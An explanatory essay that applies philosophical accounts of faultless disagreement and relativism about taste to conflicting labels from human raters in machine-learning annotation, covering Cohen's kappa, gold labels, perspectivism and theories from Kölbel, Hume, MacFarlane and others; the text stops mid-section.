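# Faultless disagreement and relativism about taste as models of disagreement between raters

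## What does it mean for two raters to disagree without fault?

A disagreement is faultless when one person judges that something is the case, another judges that it is not, and neither has made a mistake. Philosophers dispute whether any disagreements are faultless. The usual candidates concern matters of taste, such as whether a dish is tasty, a joke is funny, or one painter is better than another. On the error view, when two people contradict each other, at least one of them must be mistaken, whether they are discussing a joke or the boiling point of water. Relativists about taste hold that the same claim, such as "this joke is funny", can be true relative to one person's standard of taste and false relative to another's, so two people can contradict each other and both be right.

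Machine learning has a practical version of the same problem. Companies and researchers pay people to judge jokes, comments and chatbot replies, and then train models on those judgments. The judgments often conflict, and how to handle a conflict depends partly on what kind it is.

### Rating tasks and their labels

In a rating task, people called raters (many papers call them annotators) answer a question about an item, such as a joke or a comment. One rater's answer on one item is a label. A label is commonly a category ("toxic" or "not toxic"), a score (how funny is this, from 1 to 5?), or a choice between two outputs (which of these AI replies is better?). Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, place such tasks on a range from fairly objective, such as identifying who is speaking in a video, to extremely subjective, such as working out what the speaker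 intended.

Whether raters disagree can depend more on the question than on the item. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, illustrate this with four pictures of animals. People typically all agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but they start to differ when asked whether the animals in the same pictures are calm, neutral or playful.

Developers use labels to train and test models. They train a toxicity filter to reproduce the labels on one set of comments, then check how often it matches the labels on comments it has not seen. They also use people's choices between two AI replies to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. The usual methods for classifiers require one answer per item, called the gold label, which may come from an expert, a discussion among the raters, or a vote. Some researchers reserve "gold"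 for expert answers and call the majority's answer "silver", but either way the model is trained on a single answer, with no record of the raters who gave a different one.

A gold label is a decision by the people who build a dataset. Harvey and colleagues distinguish it from the ground truth, the true value of whatever the task is trying to measure. They say that the ground truth may be unknown or contested, and that some items may not have a single true value. A joke with the gold label "funny" is treated as funny in training, but the label doesn't settle whether the joke is funny.

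### How much do raters agree?

Most teams check how far their raters agree before they trust the labels. Suppose that two raters each say whether 100 jokes are funny, with these results:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater A: no | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two raters gave the same answer on 70 out of 100 jokes, an observed agreement of 0.70. Two people who paid no attention to the jokes would also agree fairly often. Each of these raters says yes 55% of the time. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say yes with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and both would say no with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.505.

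Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula, in which P_o stands for observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. So these two raters' agreement was about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

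It is harder to say whether 0.39 is good. Researchers have proposed scales that run from "poor" to "almost perfect", but James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. Suppose both raters said yes to 90 of the 100 jokes and disagreed on the other ten, with each rater saying yes to five. They would agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero.

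For the question of fault, kappa's more important limit is that it measures how much raters differ but not why. The 30 conflicts in the first table could have several causes. Rater B may have been tired and clicked through the last third of the jokes. The instructions may not have explained whether "funny" meant funny to the rater or funny to most people. Or A may like puns and B may hate them. The table would be the same in each case, and so would kappa, because it is calculated from the table alone.

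High agreement has the same limitation, since two raters who misread the instructions in the same way will get a high agreement score. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nearly all of whom had also managed one, and several said that high agreement does not imply correctness. Most of the managers still calculated agreement and aimed for a high figure, because outsiders expect to see one. The same researchers sort the causes of bad or conflicting labels into five, of which only the first is plainly the rater's fault: a rater's failure to follow the instructions, instructions that are too vague, items that carry too little information, the rater's own values and opinions, and the wrong choice of raters.

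Confusing these causes costs raters money. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that managers often treat all low agreement as error and reject the work of many raters, who then go unpaid. If the disagreement came from a vague question or a question of taste, those raters lost their wages for answering honestly.

### Ten raters and one joke

Now take one joke and ten raters. The question is "Is this joke funny?" Six of them answer yes and four answer no.

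Cohen's kappa works only for two raters, but Joseph Fleiss's later version handles larger groups. It starts by counting pairs of raters, and ten raters make 45 pairs. If six find the joke funny and four don't, 15 pairs agree that it is funny, six agree that it isn't, and 24, just over half, disagree. A majority label would record the joke as "funny" and drop the four dissenting answers. Before deciding whether that is sensible, we need to settle whether anyone in the 24 disagreeing pairs is wrong.

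The philosopher Max Kölbel gave the notion of a disagreement without fault an exact form. His definition, from a paper that he read to the Aristotelian Society in London in November 2003, has two parts. According to Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, there is a faultless disagreement when there are two thinkers, A and B, and a proposition p, such that:

(a) A judges that p, and B judges that not-p;

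(b) neither A nor B has made a mistake.

In Kölbel's leading case, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both have seen plenty of each painter's work and thought about it properly. Kölbel thinks that each may hold the view she ought to hold, so that it would be a mistake for either to switch. This claim is much stronger than saying that their dispute is hard to settle or that it would be rude to press the point.

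Kölbel claims only that some disagreements in an area such as taste can be faultless, so many others may still be ordinary mistakes. In one of his examples, Bob believes that the actress Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, and Paul believes that she wasn't. If both have seen the films and considered the question, perhaps neither is at fault. But if Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he may be wrong, and a photograph might show him that.

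Besides taste, he lists moral value, the justification of beliefs and probability as candidates for faultless disagreement. Two football fans who start from different assumptions might disagree about whether Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and each might be reasoning impeccably from his own.

Both parts of the definition need checking for the ten raters. Part (a) requires a single proposition that one rater accepts and the other rejects. If one rater took the question to mean "did this make you laugh?" and another took it to mean "would most people laugh?", they answered different questions, and their yes and no need not conflict. A rater who hit the wrong button produced a label that doesn't express a judgement. Part (b) fails for a rater who missed the pun or didn't recognise the politician the joke was about, and who is therefore in Bob's position. So some of the 24 pairs might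 be faultless disagreements while others are not, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

How well the definition fits also depends on the form of the label. It fits a choice between two AI replies fairly well, since Olivia and Felicity are in effect making a pairwise comparison of painters, but it fits scores less well. If one rater gives the joke a 4 and another gives it a 5, they may disagree about how funny it is, or they may find it equally funny and differ only in how readily they give fives.

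Kölbel sets out a short proof that (a) and (b) can never hold together, then argues for giving up one of its premises.

### From noise to perspectivism

For a long time, dataset builders in machine learning generally assumed that each item had one correct label and that a rater who chose a different one had made a mistake. They treated disagreement as noise and tried to remove it by training raters better, having them reconcile their differences through discussion, or taking a vote.

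Researchers within the field challenged this assumption. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed it among several "myths" of annotation and argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski later studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that they found disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, and that noise alone could not account for it. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, because random mistakes should average out as the number of raters grows.

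Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, and kept "error" for things like lapses of attention. She chose "variation" over "disagreement" because she took "disagreement" to imply that the views involved cannot all hold. A relativist about taste would dispute that implication, holding that the six and the four contradict each other and yet nobody has to be wrong.

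A year later, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, set out a programme called perspectivism, which keeps raters' differing labels as information instead of merging them into one. Weak perspectivists gather many labels per item but may still reduce them to one, while strong perspectivists use all the labels in training or evaluation.

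Perspectivism is a policy about data rather than a form of relativism, and people can adopt it for reasons that have nothing to do with taste. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and no radiologist matched the majority's decision on more than 89% of them. Presumably a patient either has the condition or doesn't. Someone who fully accepts the error view could still want to keep all 13 opinions, since they show which images are hard to diagnose.

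In 2022 Plank called aggregation the most widely adopted solution to disagreement between raters, and newer evidence suggests that it still is. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describes majority voting as standard practice, alongside a growing movement to preserve disagreement. The paper argues against majority voting, so its description deserves some caution, but a narrower survey supports it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), which covers hate speech datasets, found that most of them merge their labels into one. Forty-eight use a simple majority, 27 bring in additional raters from outside the original pool, and eight settle conflicts in meetings.

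For much of the field, readers can't tell from the published papers which practice the researchers followed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main computational linguistics venues. The papers report how researchers recruited raters for 90.4% of the tasks, but they often omit how far the raters agreed and how the researchers resolved conflicts, especially when the raters were judging model output. The study selected papers by keyword, which may have favoured papers that emphasise their human raters, so reporting across the field could be worse.

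Perspectivism now has its own recurring competition, Learning with Disagreements, in which teams build systems that predict how people's labels will differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that the third edition stopped scoring systems against a single answer and tested them on the spread of labels and the choices of individual raters. That edition also drew fewer participants than the one before. The older habit of treating disagreement as a problem persists, even among people who have just labelled data themselves. Raumanns and colleagues had students score skin images for how much hair was visible. Most of the 43 they surveyed recognised that personal interpretation affects the labels, yet many asked for clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement.

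Clearer guidelines would help if the ten raters split because half of them didn't know what "funny" was supposed to cover. But suppose they all understood the question, got the joke, and answered with care, and still split six to four. What the split shows depends on how we understand disagreement. If contradiction always means that someone is mistaken, at least four of the ten are wrong. If each rater was only reporting a private reaction, nobody contradicted anybody. If the relativists are right, the raters did contradict each other, and all ten may be correct.

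## Why might one of two conflicting raters have to be wrong?

The main argument for the error view considers both possibilities. If the joke is funny, the four raters who said no believe something untrue, and if it isn't, the six who said yes do. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so some raters are mistaken either way. The argument doesn't depend on the example being a joke. Anyone who thinks all ten raters could be right has to say where it goes wrong. Kölbel thinks it does go wrong, and he writes it out as a formal proof so that the possible weak points are easy to see.

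### The proof that no disagreement is faultless

The proof has two premises. One is a schema, a pattern that gives a separate claim for every sentence we put in place of p:

It is true that p if and only if p.

For example, it is true that the joke is funny if and only if the joke is funny. Even philosophers who think there is almost nothing more to say about truth accept the schema, apart from a few paradoxical cases such as "this sentence is false". The other premise concerns belief:

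It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.

Kölbel means that if a proposition is untrue, that is a reason not to believe it, though other reasons could outweigh it. Let p be the proposition that the joke is funny, A a rater who said yes, and B a rater who said no.

1. A believes that p.
2. B believes that not-p.
3. Suppose that p.
4. Then it is not true that not-p (from 3 and the schema).
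5. So B has made a mistake (from 2, 4 and the second premise).
6. Suppose instead that not-p.
7. Then it is not true that p (from 6 and the schema).
8. So A has made a mistake (from 1, 7 and the second premise).
9. Therefore either A or B has made a mistake.

Line 4 follows because the schema covers not-p as well as p. The claim that the joke isn't funny is true only if the joke isn't funny, and line 3 is the supposition that it is funny. Line 9 combines the two cases, on the assumption that one of them must hold.

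The proof applies to any two raters A and B who disagree, so each of the 24 disagreeing pairs among the ten raters contains a mistaken rater. It doesn't show which of the two is mistaken, because it doesn't use the number of raters on each side.

Kölbel calls people who accept the proof even for matters of taste realists. The other views each object to something different:

| View | Response to the proof |
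|---|---|
| Realism (the error view) | Accepts all of it |
| Contextualism | Accepts the reasoning, but denies that lines 1 and 2 describe disputes about taste, because A and B have different propositions in mind |
| Expressivism | Denies that "this is funny" can be true or false, so neither premise applies to it |
| Intuitionism | Rejects line 9 |
| Relativism about taste | Changes the second premise, so that a mistake is believing what isn't true from one's own perspective |

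Expressivists hold that someone who calls a joke funny is voicing an attitude instead of describing the joke. Kölbel doubts that this lets them avoid the conclusion that one rater must be wrong. If attitudes can't contradict each other, the raters don't disagree, so theirs isn't a case of faultless disagreement. If attitudes can contradict each other, we can rewrite the second premise without the word "true", as "if not-p, then it is a mistake to believe that p", and the argument reaches the same conclusion.

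Kölbel also discusses a positive reason to keep the second premise, which comes from the philosopher Huw Price. Price imagines a community in which people assert things but don't count it as a mistake to assert something untrue. If two members contradicted each other, neither would have any reason to think that one of them was wrong, so they would have little reason to discuss it. They would lose the chance to share evidence and correct each other's mistakes, and Price thinks they would soon adopt the rule that asserting something untrue is a mistake. Dataset builders who ask raters to discuss conflicting labels rely on the same rule. Kölbel agrees that it is valuable but denies that every subject needs it. Two people who disagree about how many chairs are in a room have something to sort out, but an adult who dislikes chocolate ice cream usually won't correct a child who calls it delicious.

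### Mistakes that nobody can find

A plain realist says that either the six raters or the four are wrong about the joke. She can accept that perhaps nothing would show which group it is, since our failure to identify who is wrong doesn't mean that nobody is.

Kölbel's complaint is that plain realism treats all subjects alike. When two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume that one of them has miscounted and count again, but they make no such assumption when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A plain realist could reply that people stop arguing about sardines because they have no way to settle the question. Barry Smith (2012), in *Relativism about Truth and Predicates of Taste*, points out that the realist then has to class such claims with those that may be undecidable, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the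 sum of two primes. Surely people are better placed to judge whether a dish tastes good, since they can taste it, than to settle a question about infinitely many numbers.

Moderate realists separate two kinds of fault, which Crispin Wright (2021) explains with everyday cases in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*. One is a fault of procedure, such as careless arithmetic or trusting bad eyesight. The other is getting the answer wrong. A man who can barely see the road may be right that no traffic is coming, and a person who has followed a sound procedure may have the bad luck to reach a false belief. According to the moderate realist, all ten raters may have paid attention, understood the joke and thought about it sensibly, so that none of them did anything they should have avoided, but four or six of them still have a false belief. On this view it would be pointless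 to retrain those raters and unfair to withhold their pay, even though their labels are wrong.

This explains why an argument about sardines feels different from a miscount. But Kölbel asks how a flawless method can lead to a false belief. People often reason well and still go wrong, usually because they lack some piece of evidence. A detective may accuse the wrong man, for example, because he doesn't know that somebody planted a glove. The moderate realist, however, says that the mistaken raters understood the word "funny", had all the relevant information and handled it correctly. Kölbel adds that a flawless thinker in that position should at least have been more cautious and formed no view.

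His objection assumes only that a flawless method never misleads us, not that people can find out every truth. Someone who thinks every truth is knowable can't be a moderate realist anyway, because one rater in each conflicting pair would then have denied something he could have known. A moderate realist who rejects both assumptions needs to explain what a joke's funniness is, if ten people who all understood the joke and thought about it properly can be so misled about it.

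Wright later tried a position based on intuitionist logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. In this logic, "it is not the case that neither A nor B is mistaken" doesn't imply "either A is mistaken or B is". Intuitionists accept a version of the proof that reaches the first statement, so Wright conceded that the ten raters can't all be right but declined to say that either the six or the four are wrong. Kölbel replies that when a plain realist insists that one side is wrong, the intuitionist can't deny it and can only stay silent. Wright now finds the position unsatisfactory for another reason. Even if an onlooker needn't blame anyone, a rater who thinks the joke is funny has to regard those who say it isn't as mistaken, so he can't sincerely tell them that their opinion is as good as his. Wright now proposes that, in basic matters of taste, calling an opinion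 "false" only records one's disagreement with it, without implying any fault.

### Hume's true judges

Moderate realists have trouble saying what a careful rater could have got wrong. The strongest error view for taste comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, which avoids this problem by arguing that most people don't judge well.

Hume agrees that beauty belongs to the feelings of the people who contemplate objects, not to the objects themselves. But he doesn't conclude that everyone's feelings are equally right. Nobody takes seriously a critic who puts John Ogilby, a minor poet, on a level with Milton. Hume thinks this is as absurd as saying that a pond is as big as the ocean. People believe in the equality of tastes, he says, only when they are comparing works of similar merit.

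Hume's explanation is that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce certain feelings in us, but the feelings may fail to appear when something is wrong with the person or the circumstances. A man with a fever, for example, wouldn't trust his own palate. Hume illustrates the point with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen judge a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one says he can taste a little leather and the other a little iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

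The key proved that the people who laughed were wrong, however many there were. Hume adds that the kinsmen would have had the more delicate taste even if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove. In criticism, he thinks, general rules provide the proof that the key provided in the story. We get these rules from works that have pleased people in many countries and periods. If a critic shows a doubter that a rule fits the doubter's own reactions to other works, and then that it applies to the work in front of him, the doubter must conclude that the fault lies in himself.

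A true judge, according to Hume, has five marks:

- good sense, which a critic needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose;
- delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients such as the iron in the wine;
- practice in the particular art;
- comparison, meaning wide experience of better and worse works;
- freedom from prejudice, which includes the ability to take up the point of view of the audience that the author had in mind.

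Few people have all five. Hume calls the joint verdict of those who do "the standard of taste". He therefore uses the phrase for a single standard that applies to everyone, while relativists use it for something that varies between people.

Hume's view is an argument for asking experts and ignoring the vote. Suppose two of the ten raters write comedy for a living, and both said no because the joke is a clumsy copy of a much better one. The six who said yes had never heard the original. On Hume's view, the two writers may well be right and the six wrong. To show this, we would check how much comedy the raters know, whether they caught the second meaning, and whether they have something against the comedian. Hume insists that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about like any others. Experiments can test whether people actually defer to experts in this way. Statistical models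 of rater error also give some raters more weight than others, though they typically estimate a rater's reliability from the labels themselves.

The key in the cask shows that there was iron and leather in the wine, so the kinsmen had detected something real. But it doesn't show that a hint of iron makes wine worse. Another drinker might have tasted the iron just as clearly and liked it. Neither kinsman reported both flavours, which is a reason to prefer a joint verdict to one expert's opinion.

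Hume also admits that some differences in taste are blameless on both sides, because people differ in temperament and age and live in different times and places. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy. A critic who condemns every kind of writing except his favourite has made an error, but the preferences themselves are "innocent and unavoidable", and no standard could decide between them. Comedy is especially hard for audiences from other times and places to enjoy. Hume says that French and English audiences don't enjoy the *Andria*, by the Roman playwright Terence, because the woman at the centre of the plot never appears on stage.

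That makes it awkward to use Hume for grading joke raters. If the six and the four are equally good judges who differ only in age or in their fondness for slapstick, he would have to say none of them is at fault. So his account treats some of the 24 disagreeing pairs as containing an error and others as something close to faultless disagreement. He expects the blameless differences to affect mainly how strongly people approve of a work, so they would explain a 4 against a 5 more easily than a yes against a no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* notes that his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings, so it is hard to be sure how far he meant the exception to reach.

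### Should disagreement make a rater hesitate?

John MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, argues that people don't behave as if there were one right answer about whether a joke is funny. If funniness were objective, most of us would be bad at judging it, or "humor-blind", much as some people are colour-blind. Colour-blind people are cautious when they judge what is red or green, but people who find a joke funny go on calling it funny even though they know that many others disagree and can't give any grounds for thinking that their own sense of humour is the right one.

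Suppose each of the ten raters answered by asking whether the joke amused them. If there is one right answer for everybody, this method gave at least four of them the wrong answer. It would be strange to keep relying on a method that fails so often, but people who rate jokes do so all the time.

A realist could accept that people are this unreliable. Alex Davies, in *Using “not tasty” at the Dinner Table*, mentions that Hirvonen has defended this position about food, but his own reply to MacFarlane is more modest. In some families, everyone has to eat what is on their plate, and "I don't like it" is no excuse. If a diner says "it's not tasty", the others can ask what's wrong with it, and he needs an answer about the food, such as that the pastry is soggy or that Dad didn't use the usual gravy. Without one, his claim seems unwarranted, even though he knows that he dislikes the taste. Davies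 argues that in this setting people are as careful with "not tasty" as they are with "red", so MacFarlane's argument fails there. He doesn't extend the defence to "tasty", or to someone eating an apple alone.

Some rating tasks resemble Davies's dinner table. If raters have to give a reason whenever they mark an AI reply as bad, they can point to a wrong date, but "I didn't like it" isn't an acceptable reason. The ten joke raters are more like the person eating the apple, because they only had to answer yes or no.

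MacFarlane may also make people sound more stubborn than they are. Wright imagines Patrick, who calls a rollercoaster terrific fun, then notices his companions' grey faces and says only that he is enjoying it. MacFarlane grants that people sometimes avoid calling a joke funny while still saying that it amused them. This kind of retreat is weak evidence for realism, though, because Patrick may only be giving up a claim that needed his companions' agreement. Wright has a better example of a correction. When the British comic magician Tommy Cooper had a fatal heart attack during a trick and slid down the stage curtain, most of the audience laughed until they realised that he was seriously ill. They really had been amused, but once they knew what was happening, they no longer had grounds for calling it funny.

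Smith objects to the comparison with colour because he thinks "red" should be compared with words like "sour", which describe a flavour, and people do hesitate about those. Someone who found that not even lemons tasted sour would wonder what had happened to his tongue. "Tasty" is more like "garish". Two people can agree about all the colours in a fabric and disagree about whether it is garish, without either doubting their eyesight. Smith puts words for quality, such as "balanced", between these two groups. Tasters call a wine balanced when no one element dominates. There is no chemical formula for balance, but experienced winemakers know when they have achieved it, and Smith claims that novices who try a balanced and an unbalanced sample will choose the balanced one.

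Jokes seem to allow all three kinds of judgement. Whether a joke relies on a pun is a matter of fact, and a rater who denies that there is a pun may be plainly wrong. Good timing may be like balance in wine. But the raters were asked whether the joke is funny, and "funny" looks more like "tasty" than like "sour". Smith's reply gives the realist little help with such words, since he accepts that people don't hesitate over words like "tasty", and he leaves open whether anything is objectively delicious. He does insist that calling a dish delicious isn't the same as saying that you like it. Someone who has lost her sense of taste can still recommend a dish as delicious. And a diner whom others contradict can retreat to "Well, it tastes delicious to me", which wouldn't be a retreat if that were all he had meant.

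## Are conflicting ratings only reports of personal preference?

According to contextualists, a diner who retreats to "it tastes delicious to me" may be retracting very little. They think "the joke is funny" is incomplete in the same way as "Feynman is tall". A man can be tall for a physicist without being tall for a basketball player, and the situation in which someone calls him tall determines the comparison. Similarly, "the joke is funny" would mean that the joke is funny by some standard of taste, which the speaker's situation supplies.

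Kölbel lists some options for whose standard is meant when a speaker claims that Matisse is better than Picasso. The speaker might mean that he prefers Matisse, or that Matisse ranks higher by his group's standard or by that of the experts his society recognises. If each rater means their own standard, the six who answered yes meant that the joke was funny to them, and the four who answered no meant that it wasn't funny to them. All ten can be right, and Kölbel's proof doesn't apply, because they aren't disputing a single proposition.

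MacFarlane rejects contextualism but grants that it has an obvious appeal, because it explains why people so readily call a joke funny based on their own sense of humour. It also requires no new theory of truth, since everyone already accepts that what people say with words like "I" and "tall" depends on the situation.

### The lost disagreement

MacFarlane objects that contextualism leaves no disagreement in disputes about taste. If "funny" means "funny to me", one rater's yes doesn't conflict with another's no, just as two people don't disagree when one says "My name is John" and the other replies "My name is not John". Yet people who argue about what is funny or delicious think they are disagreeing. They say "Wrong!" or "That's false", which would be a bizarre reply to someone who had only reported being amused.

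Julia Zakkou's *Faultless Disagreement* (2019) compares replies to show how calling something tasty differs from saying that one likes it. If Hannah says "I like liquorice", Sarah can answer "Oh really? Well, I don't." But if Hannah says "Liquorice is tasty", it would be strange for Sarah to answer "Oh really? Well, liquorice is not tasty." She would be more likely to say "No, it isn't", the same kind of reply she would give if they were arguing about whether Angela Merkel likes liquorice. So people base both claims on their own experience, but they dispute "Liquorice is tasty" as if it were a claim about someone else.

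Two people can seem to disagree without talking to each other. In *Disagreement about Taste*, Marques and García-Carpintero (2014) imagine two experienced food critics who independently reach opposite judgements about whether Noma is a better restaurant than Mugaritz. The critics seem to disagree, but that impression disappears if each adds "given my present standard".

Kölbel describes a case involving only one person, who believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso and that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he does some research and looks at some paintings, and by Wednesday he no longer thinks Matisse is better. Looking back, he wants to say that his belief about which painter was better was false, but that his belief about his preference was true, since he did prefer Matisse at the time. The personal version of contextualism doesn't allow him to say this, because on that view the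 two beliefs have the same content and were both true.

A rater could easily label a joke "funny" on Monday, hear the much better original on Tuesday, and ask on Wednesday to correct her label. If the label meant only that the joke amused her, she has nothing to correct, because it did. A contextualist might reply that the label was about the standard she would have after hearing the original. But then a rater who answers straight after reading a joke often won't know whether it is funny, and contextualism was supposed to explain why people answer so confidently. Experiments are needed to show whether people do take back earlier claims about taste.

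### A standard for the conversation

Some contextualists try to preserve the disagreement by holding that the people in a conversation share a standard. Keith DeRose proposed this for claims about knowledge, using the philosopher David Lewis's image of a scoreboard that changes as people talk. MacFarlane describes how the proposal would apply to jokes. "Funny" would mean funny by the sense of humour that the speakers treat as shared for the purposes of the conversation. If one speaker then says a joke is funny and the other says it isn't, they contradict each other. They might keep arguing even after noticing that their tastes differ, because each is trying to establish a common standard.

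The repair restores the disagreement but loses what made contextualism attractive, which was that both sides could be right. Zakkou points out that if "tasty" means tasty to both Hannah and Sarah, and Sarah hates liquorice, then Hannah's claim is false. The same is true of our ten raters, assuming they reported their reactions correctly. The six who said yes were wrong if "funny" means funny to all ten, and the four who said no were wrong if it means funny to most of them.

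MacFarlane objects that the repair doesn't restore enough disagreement, because people also disagree across conversations. At ten, he used to say that fish sticks were delicious. Now he says they aren't, and he takes himself to disagree with his younger self, though the two can't have a conversation. When he overhears ten-year-olds saying how funny certain knock-knock jokes are, he may think they are wrong, though they may not know he is there.

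MacFarlane's last example is about an epidemic rather than taste. Two research groups who have never heard of each other investigate its origin. One concludes that it probably spread to humans from birds, and the other concludes that it probably didn't. If someone brings the groups together, they will accept that their reports disagree. A contextualist could try to count both groups as part of one big conversation, but MacFarlane thinks a shared scoreboard makes sense only if conversations have limits.

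Raters are more like the two research groups than like friends arguing over dinner. They usually work alone and never talk to each other, so they can't develop a shared standard as they go and have one only if the instructions include it. If the instructions are to answer yes when a joke would amuse the regular readers of a particular magazine, a yes and a no contradict each other, and one of the raters is wrong. If the only instruction is the question "Is this joke funny?", a contextualist should expect each rater to fall back on their own standard, so the 24 conflicting pairs may contain no contradictions.

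When raters meet to reconcile their labels, they may settle on a new standard. A rater who then changes her answer from no to yes isn't necessarily correcting an error, since she may now be using "funny" differently.

### Conflict without contradiction

A contextualist can also accept that the two raters' literal claims are compatible and look for the conflict elsewhere. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people often express real disagreements through statements that are literally compatible. People who all know Feynman's height may still argue about whether he is tall, because they disagree about how tall someone has to be to count as tall. In another example, people on a sports radio programme argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They agreed about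 the races he had run, so the dispute may have been about what the word "athlete" should cover.

Plunkett and Sundell use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for this kind of dispute, in which people tacitly argue over how best to use a word. Their explanation has the advantage of needing no special theory of taste, because people do this with all sorts of words. It also fits some arguments between raters well. If two people understand a sarcastic comment in the same way but argue about whether to label it "toxic", they are probably arguing about what "toxic" should cover.

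But people can want to use a word in a certain way for all kinds of reasons. Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, imagines an ignorant art critic who has always refused to praise a certain painter, but then becomes infatuated with her and calls her painting beautiful. His reason for using the word has nothing to do with the painting. Marques concludes that people could negotiate over how to use "beautiful" without having a dispute about beauty. Karczewska (2016), in *Disagreement about Taste as Disagreement about the Discourse*, accepts that metalinguistic negotiation explains a great many disputes but argues that it fails for "tasty", the most typical case. This seems right for simple reactions. Someone who tries the soup and says "that's not tasty" is usually talking about the soup, not about how to use the word.

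Marques and García-Carpintero look for the conflict in what people want. Someone who says that Noma is the better restaurant would normally rather be invited to Noma than to Mugaritz. If two people with opposite preferences have to eat together, at least one will be disappointed. Marques and García-Carpintero suggest that people tend to presume that others share their standards and are disposed to coordinate with them. Young children learn what to eat from those around them, and eating as the group did may have been one of the first requirements for survival. This would explain why people who accept that tastes vary still feel that they disagree about a dish.

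A clash of preferences can't be the whole explanation, though. "I'd rather go to Noma" and "I'd rather go to Mugaritz" express the same clash, and nobody would reply to either with "That's false." The presumption that standards are shared must be part of the explanation too. It is also unclear why raters would need to coordinate about a joke they each read alone. They have more of a practical conflict when they choose between AI replies, because a developer who trains one model for everyone may be unable to give them all the replies they prefer.

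Buekens (2009), in *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste*, argues that a speaker who calls a roller coaster fun both asserts that it is fun by her standards and expresses her enthusiasm for it. Someone who answers "No, it's not fun" rejects that attitude, even though her assertion may be true. On this account, "According to my standards, the roller coaster is fun" starts less of an argument because it makes the same assertion without expressing the enthusiasm. Buekens also thinks that this kind of disagreement has to be public, and that people who successfully hide their attitudes aren't actively disagreeing. By that test, raters who never see each other's labels aren't disagreeing either. Plunkett and Sundell, however, think people can disagree without communicating, as David Lewis and Hegel did about philosophical method. On their view, raters who never meet can still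 disagree, provided their attitudes conflict.

Zakkou's own solution is that Hannah and Sarah each convey not only their preferences but also that their own standard of taste is superior. What they literally say about liquorice can be true for both of them, but they can't both have the superior standard. Since this doesn't depend on a shared standard, it could also apply to people who have never met. However, one of them still seems to be at fault, because if each implies that her standard is better than the other's, at least one implies something false. The solution also makes people sound rather conceited. A child who calls chocolate ice cream delicious is hardly claiming to have a better palate than his teacher, and a rater who clicks "yes" after laughing at a joke probably isn't comparing her sense of humour with anyone else's.

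### Laughs instead of claims

Expressivists treat the raters' answers as expressions of attitude, not as claims. For A. J. Ayer, someone who says that Grace Kelly is prettier than another actress is only expressing a preference, and such preferences have no logical relations to each other. Ayer thought that people who appear to argue about values are really arguing about some related question of fact. He accepted the paradoxical conclusion that people never dispute questions of value. On his view, six of the ten labels express amusement and four express a lack of it, so the labels don't contradict each other.

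Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, tries to allow for real disagreement by constructing a logic in which attitudes can be inconsistent with each other. Kölbel objects to both philosophers' expressivism, since Ayer's raters may be blameless but don't disagree. Blackburn does let raters disagree, but his logic is enough for Kölbel to repeat his proof without the word "true".

Expressivists have a good explanation of why judgements of taste are so closely connected to what people want. Kölbel says that if a learner calls chocolate ice cream delicious but has no inclination to eat it under normal conditions, others will think she hasn't mastered the word. But people also use "funny" and "fun" when they aren't expressing any feeling. An editor who says "If the joke is funny, print it" may not have read the joke yet. If "funny" only served to express amusement, it is hard to see what it would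 mean in his sentence. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Buekens takes it seriously and gives a similar example. Someone summing up a large survey of theme parks says that a roller coaster is fun. She is reporting what many people think, whether or not she enjoyed the ride.

### Three ways to ask about a joke

That last example matters for rating tasks, because a rater can use the same word to report her own reaction or to predict other people's. Dataset builders can ask about either one directly:

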